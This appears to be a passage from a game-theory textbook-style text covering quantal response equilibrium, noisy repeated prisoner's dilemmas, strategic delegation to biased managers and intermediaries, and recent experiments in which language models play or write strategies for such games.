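Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that this freedom makes the general theory impossible to refute with data from a single game. For any finite normal-form game, any pattern of play that gives every move positive probability is a QRE under some set of errors that average zero for every move. This remains true if the errors for different moves must be independent or must have the same distribution, as long as they don't have to meet both conditions.

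In an example in the style of Goeree and colleagues' primer, one move pays 1 and another pays 2. The player judges the better move correctly. For the worse move, the error is +2 with probability 90% and −18 otherwise, which averages zero. The player therefore picks the worse move 90% of the time, because it then looks as if it pays 3. The same construction works for any other percentage.

An early draft of this criticism led Goeree, Holt and Palfrey to write *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), which puts four conditions on the response itself. Every move has positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. A move becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises while those of the other moves stay the same. A move with a higher expected payoff is also more likely than one with a lower payoff.

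The last condition alone rules out most patterns of play in the 9-to-1 game. If Column played Left less than 10% of the time, Row would favour Down, Left would pay Column more than Right would, and Column would have to play Left more than half the time, a contradiction. Similar steps show that Row must play Up at least half the time and Column must play Left between 10% and 50% of the time. That region covers a fifth of all possible combinations, and all six sessions with the 90-cent prize fall inside it. The sessions with safe and risky moves violate the same condition unless the payoffs are adjusted for risk aversion, so data can reject regular QRE.

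Haile and colleagues accept that these conditions can be tested but point out that they are extra assumptions. The condition about a move's own payoff follows if the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change, but people might make larger errors about larger sums. Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare behaviour across several games. They say researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game, whereas Goeree and colleagues say in their primer that the norm is to use the same model for all versions. A λ measured on one task is useful to someone relying on an intermediary only if it predicts the intermediary's errors on the next task.

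Language models do poorly on this test. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had models play a bluffing game. Each player holds a number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and decides when to challenge the other's claim. A simple bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as every QRE version they tried. Presenting the game differently raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A logit response with a fixed λ depends only on the payoffs, so it can't explain the increase. Pechon-Elkins and Chun treat their fitted λ values as summaries of behaviour under particular payoffs rather than measures of a model's rationality.

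### Recommendations that players don't quite follow

Players in an ordinary QRE err independently, but in a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator can coordinate them. The mediator picks a combination of moves at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own move. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. A traffic light is an example, since a driver who sees red expects the crossing traffic to have green and so has good reason to stop.

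In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) relax the requirement of perfect obedience. For each recommendation, they multiply a player's average gain from disobeying it by the probability that the mediator gives it. Perfect obedience requires this product to be zero or less, but they allow it to be as large as a fixed amount, called the slack. For example, if a player would gain 0.5 by ignoring a recommendation that comes up 20% of the time, a slack of 0.1 is just enough. Many distributions usually meet these conditions, and they select the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to giving every combination of moves the same probability.

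Their existence proof starts from a Nash equilibrium, which every finite game has. No player can gain by departing from it, so it meets the conditions even with zero slack, and at least one distribution always qualifies. The qualifying distributions form a closed, bounded, convex set, on which entropy has exactly one maximum, so each choice of slack gives a single prediction. If the slack is large enough, the conditions exclude nothing and the prediction is uniformly random play.

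The slack applies to the weighted gain, so it permits much stronger temptations to disobey rare recommendations than common ones. Zhao and colleagues scale the payoffs so that the largest possible gain from disobeying is 1. A slack of 0.01 then puts no limit on the temptation to ignore a recommendation that comes up 1% of the time. An evacuation order, for example, is rare but important to follow.

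They first fitted the model to an experiment by Selten and Thorsten Chmura with twelve two-by-two games, in which 108 groups of eight people played 200 rounds each. They measured the distance between predicted and observed play with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The correlated model averaged 0.0040, compared with 0.0093 for logit QRE and 0.0847 for Nash equilibrium. The correlated model was clearly better than logit QRE in four games and clearly worse in one, and in the other seven the difference was too small to be sure of.

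Zhao and colleagues then collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six older OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

| Players | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| AI and AI | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human and AI | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Both models describe people far better than they describe AI systems, and that difference is much larger than the difference between the models. The correlated model's advantage comes partly from its flexibility. In a two-by-two game it has four adjustable slacks, while logit QRE has one parameter, λ, and Zhao and colleagues scored both models on the same data they had used to fit them.

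Logit QRE fits the human–AI games better overall and in nine of the twelve individually. Zhao and colleagues constructed the data for these games by multiplying the frequencies of human moves from the old experiment by those of AI moves from the new one, as if the two sides had chosen independently, so no person played against an AI system. They suggest that this favours logit QRE, which assumes independent choices. That can be only part of the explanation, because the AI systems that played each other also chose separately, with no shared signal. No player, human or AI, received recommendations from a mediator, so the slacks measure how far play was from a correlated equilibrium, not how often players disobeyed recommendations.

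## Repeated prisoner's dilemma with execution errors

Two traders exchange goods every week. Each can send what they promised (cooperate) or send something inferior and keep the difference (defect). Their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with trader 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Trader 2: Cooperate | Trader 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trader 1: Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Trader 1: Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

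In a single exchange, each trader does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get 1 when both could have had 3. If they expect to keep trading, the prospect of punishment next week can make cooperation worthwhile. The best-known rule for this is tit-for-tat, popularized by Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

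Suppose each trader's warehouse sometimes packs the wrong box. With probability ε, an intended "cooperate" goes out as "defect", or the other way round. The partner sees only what arrives and can't tell a packing error from deliberate cheating. The incumbent in the entry game rarely has to carry out its threat, but here the traders repeatedly have to decide whether to punish because errors keep occurring.

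### How one slip becomes a feud

Suppose both traders play tit-for-tat and trader 1's warehouse sends inferior goods by mistake. The next week, trader 2 sends inferior goods in return, while trader 1 sends good ones because it has just received good ones. The week after that, they swap roles. They keep alternating until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both of them defecting.

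The table gives the probability of each outcome next week. C stands for cooperate, D for defect, and trader 1's move comes first.

| Executed this week | Intended next week | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| **CD** | DC | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DC** | CD | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
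| **DD** | DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each column of this table adds up to 1, so if all four outcomes have probability 1/4 this week, they all have probability 1/4 next week. Because slips can take play from any outcome to any other, the probabilities approach this even split from any starting point. In the long run each trader cooperates half the time and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however small ε is. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that they would do just as well by tossing coins. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise.

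Rarer slips do delay the decline. The probability that a trader cooperates in week t is

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^t / 2.

With a 1% slip rate, the chance that a trader cooperates is 93% in week 8 and 57% in week 100. The guarantee of cooperation therefore fails for traders who trade indefinitely, but it only weakens for those who stop after a few weeks.

Permanent punishment does even worse. If both traders cooperate until either one defects and then defect for good, a 1% slip rate ends their cooperation after about 50 weeks on average. After that, they get little more than 1 a week.

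### Forgiving, waiting and atoning

A generous tit-for-tat player always returns cooperation but forgives some defections. If both players forgive a random share g of defections and slip at a small rate ε, each fails to cooperate in about ε/g of rounds, so the loss is proportional to the slip rate. With g at one-third and a 1% slip rate, each cooperates in about 97% of rounds, compared with 50% under ordinary tit-for-tat.

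g has an upper limit. Defecting once against a cooperating partner gains 5 − 3 = 2. The partner punishes in the next round with probability 1 − g, and a defector who has gone back to cooperating then gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss of 3(1 − g) outweighs the gain only if g is below one-third. The limit is lower if the game might end before the punishment comes. With a 7/8 chance of another round, it is about 24%. Molander found that generosity within such limits doesn't expose a player to exploitation. It still loses points against a partner who always defects, because each act of forgiveness earns 0 instead of 1.

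Another repair is tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, so a single slip has no consequences beyond its own round. But a partner who notices this can defect every other round without ever being punished. The partner then averages 4 per round and the tit-for-two-tats player 1.5.

The third repair is to atone. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) analyses contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. This strategy gives each player a good or bad standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing can punish a partner in bad standing by defecting, without losing good standing. Contrite players defect only when they are in good standing and their partner is not.

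If trader 1's warehouse defects by mistake, trader 1 cooperates the next week and accepts the punishment. In the third week both are in good standing and cooperate again. Each earns 5 over the first two weeks instead of 6.

The next table shows what two players who follow the same rule earn per round in the long run if each makes an execution error 1% of the time.

| Rule | Average payoff | What a player has to know |
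|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | Partner's last move |
| Permanent punishment | 1.03 | Whether either player has ever defected |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | Partner's last move |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | Partner's last two moves |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | Both players' executed moves and standings |

Generous and patient players don't need to know anything about their own moves. Contrite players need to know what they actually did, but not what they intended, because they atone for every unprovoked defection. A player could instead atone only after an accident, which would require comparing the intended move with the executed one. If the player otherwise follows the contrite rule, this leads to the same behavior, because all of the player's unprovoked defections are accidents.

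So contrition depends on an intermediary who reports mistakes. If the warehouse doesn't tell trader 1 that it sent the wrong box, trader 1 sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliates. Boerlijst and colleagues describe the same problem when a player misreads the partner's move. The players then take turns defecting, as under tit-for-tat, and their payoffs average 2.5 per round until another error occurs.

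Contrition is very stable if the players agree on what happened. Sugden showed that when everyone is contrite and slips are rare but possible, anyone who departs from the rule does worse. Boerlijst and colleagues raised the temptation payoff from 5 to 5.5 and ran 100 simulations, starting with only constant defectors and gradually introducing new strategies. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of them.

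Generous players do poorly among constant defectors. According to Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), generosity works best when the other players haven't adapted to noise, and contrition works better once they have. They also tested Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift), in which a player cooperates if both made the same move in the last round. After a slip or a misread move, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. But a Pavlov player cooperates every other round against a constant defector, and Wu and Axelrod concluded that the strategy isn't robust.

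### What people do

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle execution errors. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play for money against a series of anonymous partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. In the main versions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had.

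The table covers the last four games each person played. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people used and simulated what each strategy would earn against that mix.

| Benefit ÷ cost | People | Cooperation | Always defected | Best-earning strategy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72 | 32% | 29% | Always defect |
| 2 | 52 | 49% | 17% | Defect permanently after two rounds in a row with a defection |
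| 2.5 | 64 | 61% | 14% | Defect twice after two defections in a row |
| 4 | 90 | 59% | 23% | Tit-for-two-tats |

At the lowest ratio, the errors make constant defection the only equilibrium. Without them, cooperating throughout with a partner who punishes any defection permanently would be worth 1 point a round, or 8 in all, compared with 3 for defecting at once. An error rate of one in eight is too high for any punishment to sustain cooperation at that ratio. Cooperative equilibria remain at the three higher ratios, where people cooperated much more.

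Players were also patient at those ratios, where 63–67% kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. Only 42% did so in a control version with a ratio of 4 and no errors, which 48 people played. Another 58 people played with an error rate of 1/16, and 77% of them kept cooperating after the first defection. Overall cooperation in that version was 82%, about the same as without errors (78%). Many players said afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an accident. Tit-for-tat accounted for only 6–9% of play at the three higher ratios, and nobody seems to have used Pavlov.

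At a ratio of 4, one patient strategy is an equilibrium only because of the errors. Its users defect permanently once two rounds in a row have contained a defection. A partner could defect in the first round without later losses if there were no errors, but errors make this risky because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that the strategy is an equilibrium for error rates between 3.3% and 27.8%.

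Strategies that defect first and then play patiently would have earned slightly more than any cooperative strategy in use, by 0.2% at a ratio of 4 and about 5% at a ratio of 2, but nobody seems to have tried them. At a ratio of 4, nearly a quarter of people always defected, even though they earned almost 30% less than tit-for-two-tats players. Some of them hardly ever cooperated, so they had little chance to learn what cooperation would earn them.

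The estimates depend on a list of twenty candidate strategies. None was contrite, although players had the information they needed to play a contrite strategy. The games also lasted only about eight rounds, which makes it hard to tell a long punishment from a permanent one. However, FORRT's atlas of replications records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the main result of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016.

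### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the traders' game. They turned the strategies into code and ran matches of 1,000 rounds, some with a 10% chance of reversing each move. At that error rate, two players who always intend to cooperate would average 2.89 points per round, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25.

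With the basic prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 against each other without errors and 2.07 with them, which is worse than tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's fell from 3.00 to 2.62. The average with errors for Claude's cooperative strategies rose to 2.51 when it first planned for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted the plan to the game. Both models are now old, and the results may be a poor guide to current ones. *Not a Monolith* (2026) applies the same design, including the 10% error rate, to newer models from four Chinese labs and reports that their cooperative equilibria differ from lab to lab.

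Willis and colleagues also simulated populations in which players with high payoffs gradually replaced the others. Errors generally made aggressive players more likely to take over. For strategies that Claude had revised after criticising its own first draft, the share of such takeovers rose from 16% to 37% in populations that started evenly mixed. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression. When errors are possible, a partner who breaks a run of cooperation may have done so by accident rather than to exploit the other player, so retaliation is harder to justify.

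An apology could help a partner tell a slip from a deliberate defection, but only if better behaviour follows. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of identical models how a previous round had supposedly gone, let them apologise and then asked for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but went on defecting even when the partner cooperated. In a second experiment, the models could back an apology by taking over part of the partner's penalty. After one side had defected, such apologies led to mutual cooperation when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro played a copy of itself, but not when Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral did. The experiment had no execution errors, so it doesn't show whether the models would recognise a slip. A contrite player atones by cooperating while its partner defects, which is harder to fake than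 an apology.

### Cover for deliberate defection

Any relationship that relies on punishment has the same difficulty. A landlord who excuses one late payment because the bank may have been at fault also excuses one that the tenant delayed on purpose. Harsher punishment can make up for punishing less often, but it also does more harm when an innocent slip is punished.

A longer record makes deliberate cheating easier to detect, because the share of deliveries that go wrong by accident varies less over a longer run. Suppose a trader knows that 10% of an honest partner's deliveries go wrong by accident. Out of 100 deliveries, about 10 will be bad, and there is only about a 2% chance of more than 16. If the trader punishes only above 16, a partner who deliberately cheats on 5% of occasions will average 14 bad deliveries and usually escape punishment. Over 1,000 deliveries, the trader can set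 the limit at 120, which an honest partner will rarely exceed. The cheat will average 140 and usually be caught.

If the trader waits for 1,000 deliveries, a cheating partner keeps the gains in the meantime, and such a distant punishment won't deter a partner who may soon stop trading. The trader also has to know the true accident rate. If the rate is 10% but the partner can pass it off as 14%, the partner can keep making up the difference by cheating, however long the record is.

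## Firms that compete through biased managers

The owner of a firm can sometimes earn more through a manager who consistently wants something other than profit, as long as rival firms know about the bias. Mistakes are different, since a trader would normally prefer a warehouse that never packs the wrong box.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they sell Q units between them, the price is 12 − Q. Each firm chooses its quantity without seeing the other's, a setup that economists call a Cournot duopoly. Firm 1 earns (12 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, so its best reply to firm 2's quantity is

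q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2.

Firm 2's best reply has the same form, and both formulas hold only when each firm sells 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Firm 1 would do better if it could convince firm 2 that it was going to sell 6. Firm 2 would then sell 3, the price would be 3, and firm 1 would earn 18. But firm 2 has no reason to believe such an announcement, because if firm 2 did cut back to 3, firm 1 would prefer to sell 4.5.

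### Paying for sales

The owner of firm 1 can get around this by hiring a manager who really does want to sell 6. Suppose the manager's pay rises with the firm's profit plus a bonus of k for every unit sold. The manager then tries to maximize (12 − q₁ − q₂ + k)q₁, as an owner would if each unit cost −k to make. If firm 2's owner sees the contract and still chooses firm 2's quantity in person, firm 1 sells 4 + 2k/3 and firm 2 sells 4 − k/3. Firm 1's profit is

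16 + 4k/3 − 2k²/9,

which is highest at k = 3. The manager acts as though someone paid the firm 3 for every unit it made. Firm 1 sells 6 and earns 18, while firm 2 sells 3 and earns 9.

The bonus needn't make the manager more expensive, because the owner can lower the fixed salary to compensate. Its size doesn't have to be exactly right either. A bonus of 1 raises the profit to 17.1, and any bonus below 6 gives a higher profit than no bonus. At 6, the manager sells 8 units and the profit is back to 16.

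The same method works when production is costly. If half of a manager's pay depends on profit and half on revenue, the manager counts only half of each unit's cost and so produces more than the owner would.

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, trace the term "strategic delegation" to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. They credit John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Steven Sklivas (1987) with the formal models of it in markets.

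### When both owners do it

Firm 2's owner can hire a biased manager too. If firm 1's manager gets a bonus of 3, firm 2's owner does best by offering a bonus of 2.25, which raises firm 2's profit from 9 to 10.1 and cuts firm 1's from 18 to 11.8. Firm 1's owner then does better with a slightly smaller bonus. Both owners are content with their bonuses only if each bonus is 2.4.

| | Perceived cost per unit | Quantities | Price | Profits |
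|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither owner delegates** | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| **Only firm 1's owner delegates** | −3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| **Both owners delegate** | −2.4 and −2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both owners are worse off than if both had run their own firms, but neither can gain by being the only one to drop the bonus. An owner who did so would earn only 10.24, because the other firm's manager would still be aggressive. The owners are in the same position as the traders in the prisoner's dilemma. Customers benefit because the price falls from 4 to 2.4.

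The result is different if the firms compete on price. Suppose their products differ somewhat, and each firm sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Owners who set the prices themselves each charge 4 and earn 32. A manager who acts as though costs were higher than they are will charge more, and the rival will respond by charging more too. If both owners choose such managers, each firm charges about 4.36 and earns about 33.3, so both owners gain from the bias and customers pay more. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) shows that this contrast holds in general. Owners who compete on quantity reward managers for an extra unit by more than the profit it brings, while owners who compete on price reward them by less. Under quantity competition, the distortion is smaller when the owners are unsure of their costs and larger when the firms' costs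 tend to move together.

A manager's visible bias helps the owner only by changing what the other side does. In a two-player zero-sum game it can't help, because an opponent who knows how the manager will play can always hold the owner's payoff to the security level or below.

### Managers who refuse to give way

Huck and colleagues tested the theory with 72 students in Berlin, who played as owners and managers. In each of 15 "years", the owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one with a sales bonus (2.4 in the units used above). All four people in a market saw both choices before the managers picked their quantities. If the managers play as the theory predicts, the bonus is the better choice whatever the other owner does.

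Owners chose it in only 16–27% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment. In one version, every owner chose the plain contract in each of the last five years, even though the firms they faced changed from year to year.

The managers' behavior explains why. When only one manager had a bonus, that manager was predicted to sell 5.6 and the other 3.2, but managers with the bonus averaged 4.8 to 5.3 and those without it 4.1 to 4.6. In the version where the same two firms met throughout, an owner who alone paid the bonus earned about 11.7, compared with a predicted 17.9. Given how the managers played, the plain contract was the better choice for every owner in all versions.

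Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers without a bonus disliked earning less than their rivals and were willing to give up some of their own pay to punish them. An owner therefore gains an advantage from hiring an aggressive manager only if the rival firm's manager responds in a purely self-interested way.

### Contracts that everyone can see

The owners end up with 11.52 each partly because their contracts can only offer a bonus per unit. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990), in *Observable Contracts*, allow a wider range of contracts, which all the players can see. They show that any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, can then become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In the duopoly, one such outcome is for each firm to sell 3 units at a price of 6. Each owner then earns 18, the most that both can earn at once.

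For example, each owner could pay the manager a fixed fee if the firm's profit reaches 18, and nothing otherwise. If both firms sell 3, both managers get the fee, and neither has a reason to sell more. But this contract doesn't exclude other outcomes. If both managers flood the market, the price is zero, and neither can reach the target by changing output alone.

The *folk theorem* is the result that patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* classifies Fershtman and colleagues' result as a partial folk theorem for games that the delegates play only once. In these games, the visible contracts sustain the outcome, as the threat of later punishment does for the two traders. The contracts also make the outcome harder to predict, since the same two owners might earn 11.52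 or 18 depending on which contracts they can write.

### Hidden and rewritten contracts

Now suppose that firm 2 can't see the contract but expects firm 1's manager to sell 6, and therefore sells 3. Firm 1's owner can secretly drop the bonus, have the manager sell 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. Firm 2 can work this out, so it won't cut back to 3. The only quantities that neither firm would secretly change are the original 4 and 4, so hiding the contract removes the whole advantage. Related problems arise when a rival sees the commitment but sometimes misreads it, and when guards carry out patrols imperfectly.

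Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved that hidden contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing the agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and the principal and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. For example, an owner who can't measure profit reliably may have to pay the manager on sales anyway. A rival who knows this will expect an aggressive manager without seeing the contract.

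Publishing the contract doesn't help if firm 1's owner and manager can rewrite it in secret. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, they can cancel the bonus and share the extra profit of 2.25, so firm 2 has no more reason to trust a published contract than a hidden one. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, examine when public contracts can still commit their parties despite secret renegotiation, in a model where agents know things about themselves that their principals don't. This can hinder renegotiation because the principal may not know which terms the agent would accept.

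Open renegotiation can instead help owners collude. In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, the owners in a Cournot duopoly can observe and revise the contracts before they become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can now coordinate on any market equilibrium that gives them at least what they would earn from delegation without renegotiation. In the example above, they can sustain any result from 11.52 each up to the cartel profit of 18 each, because breaking the agreement would return them to 11.52.

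### Tough agents in bargaining

Even if a contract is hidden, the other side can often see that someone has hired an agent. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that this alone can create a commitment. In their example, a proposer makes one of two offers. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who wants money accepts either offer, so the proposer makes the low one. A threat to reject it would be no more credible than the incumbent's threat of a price war.

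The responder can hire an agent to answer instead. A tough contract pays the agent only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. A proposer who sees this contract makes the high offer, so hiring the agent is worthwhile if it costs the responder less than $4 in total.

If the contract is hidden, the proposer has to consider that it might be weak, meaning that it pays the agent for accepting anything. The high offer earns the proposer $1 for certain. The low offer earns, on average, $5 times the chance that the contract is weak, so the proposer should make the high offer if the contract has at least a four-fifths chance of being tough. This leads to two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires an agent, usually or always on the tough contract, and gets the high offer. In the other, the responder doesn't hire anyone, because the proposer would expect any agent to accept a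 low offer.

Both kinds of equilibrium pass Selten's trembling-hand test, but Koçkesen and Ok find the second kind, in which the responder hires no agent, unreasonable. A responder who pays for an agent on the weak contract does worse than one who answers in person, so a proposer who meets an agent should conclude that the contract is tough. The equilibrium without an agent survives only if the proposer treats the hiring as a mistake, and Koçkesen and Ok think such a mistake is unlikely because hiring takes time, money and thought.

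Katz, and Fershtman and Kalai (1997) in *Unobserved Delegation*, had already given examples of games with an equilibrium in which players delegate under hidden contracts. Koçkesen and Ok extend the argument to a large class of games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. They prove that a player will hire an agent in every equilibrium that passes their stricter test if two conditions hold. First, hiring must be cheap enough. Second, the original game must have a Nash equilibrium that is better for that player than the subgame perfect outcome and in which the other player's moves are still sensible at every stage. Their model allows only one side to hire an agent and assumes that nobody renegotiates the contract once play begins.

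*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) studied delegates in an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. Responders whose arrangement with a delegate was hidden from the proposer ended up with a smaller share. Proposers thought that delegates would be more willing to accept a tough offer than the responders themselves. Koçkesen and Ok consider the opposite inference reasonable. Their reasoning depends on the proposer asking why anyone would pay for a weak agent, but people may just assume that a hired agent cares less about unfair treatment.

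Fershtman and Gneezy also found that proposers got a larger share when they made their offers through a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't be the reason, since a proposer moves first and can commit to a low offer without a delegate. Huck and colleagues mention another possible reason: responders may hesitate to reject an unfair offer if the rejection also hurts the delegate. In that case, even an unbiased delegate would protect the proposer from punishment.

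### Bias that encourages research

An agent's bias can also be useful when there is no rival to influence. Companies often leave decisions to people who can, with effort, find out more than head office knows. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) models a principal who chooses which decisions to allow an agent. The agent then decides how hard to investigate, learns the facts with a probability that depends on this effort, and picks one of the allowed decisions.

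Suppose a regional director has to set a budget. The right figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and head office and the director each dislike being far from their preferred figure. The director always wants 0.1 more than head office does. Without research, head office would choose 0.5 and the director 0.6. Head office can forbid everything between 0.5 and 0.71. A director who hasn't done the research will then choose 0.5, which is closer to 0.6 than 0.71 is. Head office would have chosen that figure itself, but the director likes it less than 0.6 and so has more reason to do the research.

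If the director were unbiased, the director and head office would both prefer 0.5 in the absence of research. Head office could still create a gap around 0.5, but an uninformed director would then choose a figure that was worse for both. With a small bias, head office loses less by penalizing ignorance. In either case, the gap sometimes prevents a well-informed director from choosing the right figure.

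Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of research costs, a principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. When the bias is small, the best rule forbids the decision an uninformed agent would prefer, along with those close to it, and caps high decisions. If research is very expensive, it can be best to permit one decision that both sides consider too high whatever the facts are. An agent who learns that a very high figure is needed will choose it, and having that option makes research more attractive. If the agent already knows the facts, this benefit disappears and the principal wants as little bias as possible.

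Ball and Gao also cite an older example of useful bias, from the economist Kenneth Rogoff. A government may promise low inflation and later be tempted to break its promise. Rogoff showed in 1985 that the government can reduce this problem by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than it does. Like the sales bonus, the appointment is a commitment, but it guards against the government's own later wishes.

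A principal may also accept a bias that has no benefit of its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes when to delegate to an AI system whose values differ from the principal's. A capable but imperfectly aligned system that can handle a wider range of problems may be worth more on average than a perfectly aligned one that can handle fewer. But delegating every decision, whatever the problem, requires near-perfect alignment.

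### One agent for both sides

The two firms could also put the same agent in charge of their sales. If both owners paid the agent a share of their profits, the agent would earn the most by selling 6 units in total, for a joint profit of 36. Andrea Prat and Aldo Rustichini studied situations in which several principals pay the same agents, which they called "games played through agents".

Cartels and online platforms can coordinate rivals in a similar way. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) study when such an intermediary has no effect on the outcome, whatever its goals. Each player can authorize the intermediary to choose a move for them, and the intermediary picks a combination of moves, possibly at random. If a player withdraws, a weak intermediary can't respond, so the others make their planned moves, while a strong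 one can have all the others punish that player, even if doing so also hurts them.

A weak intermediary couldn't hold the duopolists to 3 units each, because either owner could withdraw, sell 4.5 and earn 20.25 while the other firm kept selling 3. A strong intermediary could respond to a withdrawal by having the other firm sell 12 units, which would push the price to zero. An owner who withdrew could then earn no more than zero, so both would accept the cartel profit of 18 each.

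Even a weak intermediary can change how people play when no move is dominant. In rock-paper-scissors, independent players choose each move a third of the time. An intermediary can pick one move at random and have both players make it. Every round is then a draw, and a player who stops using the intermediary can't expect to do better. Because the game is zero-sum, the players' average payoff stays at zero, but the prediction that they choose independently is wrong.

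Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg identify exactly which games have only one possible outcome under a strong intermediary. In these games, after a suitable rescaling of the payoffs, each player has a move that guarantees them at least a certain amount. If everyone makes that move, each player gets exactly their own guaranteed amount, and any other combination of moves gives the players less in total. An intermediary who chose another combination would leave at least one player with less than their guaranteed amount, and that player would refuse to delegate.

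Even when each player has a dominant move, a strong intermediary can sometimes produce a different outcome. In the traders' prisoner's dilemma, each trader can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, but a strong intermediary can offer both of them 3 by having them cooperate. A weak intermediary can't, since either trader would withdraw and defect. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg find that a single pure outcome under a weak intermediary requires a similar structure, but each player's payoffs can also be shifted by amounts that depend only on what the others do.

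A regulator can use these results to prevent collusion with modest fines or payments, often much smaller than those needed to make the desired move dominant. In many two-player contests, such as those over a prize or a patent, the regulator doesn't need to change the incentives at all. If the contest has a strict equilibrium without randomization, a weak intermediary can't replace it with an agreement to put in less effort.

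### Delegating to software

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people bargain more fairly in some settings when they program an AI agent in advance, but that delegating to AI can also lead to more cheating. A program written before the offers arrive can act as a commitment, much like the tough agent in Koçkesen and Ok's example. It can also make a person feel less directly involved in a dishonest act, so the effect on behavior may depend on whether the task tempts people to be unfair or to lie.

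An owner can also easily bias a software executor by giving it false information. According to *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed that people can gain by misreporting their interests to a "no-regret" learning program that plays for them. Over many rounds, such a program does about as well as it would have by always playing the best single move. Whether misreporting helps depends on the rules of the game, and the answer differs between first-price and second-price auctions.

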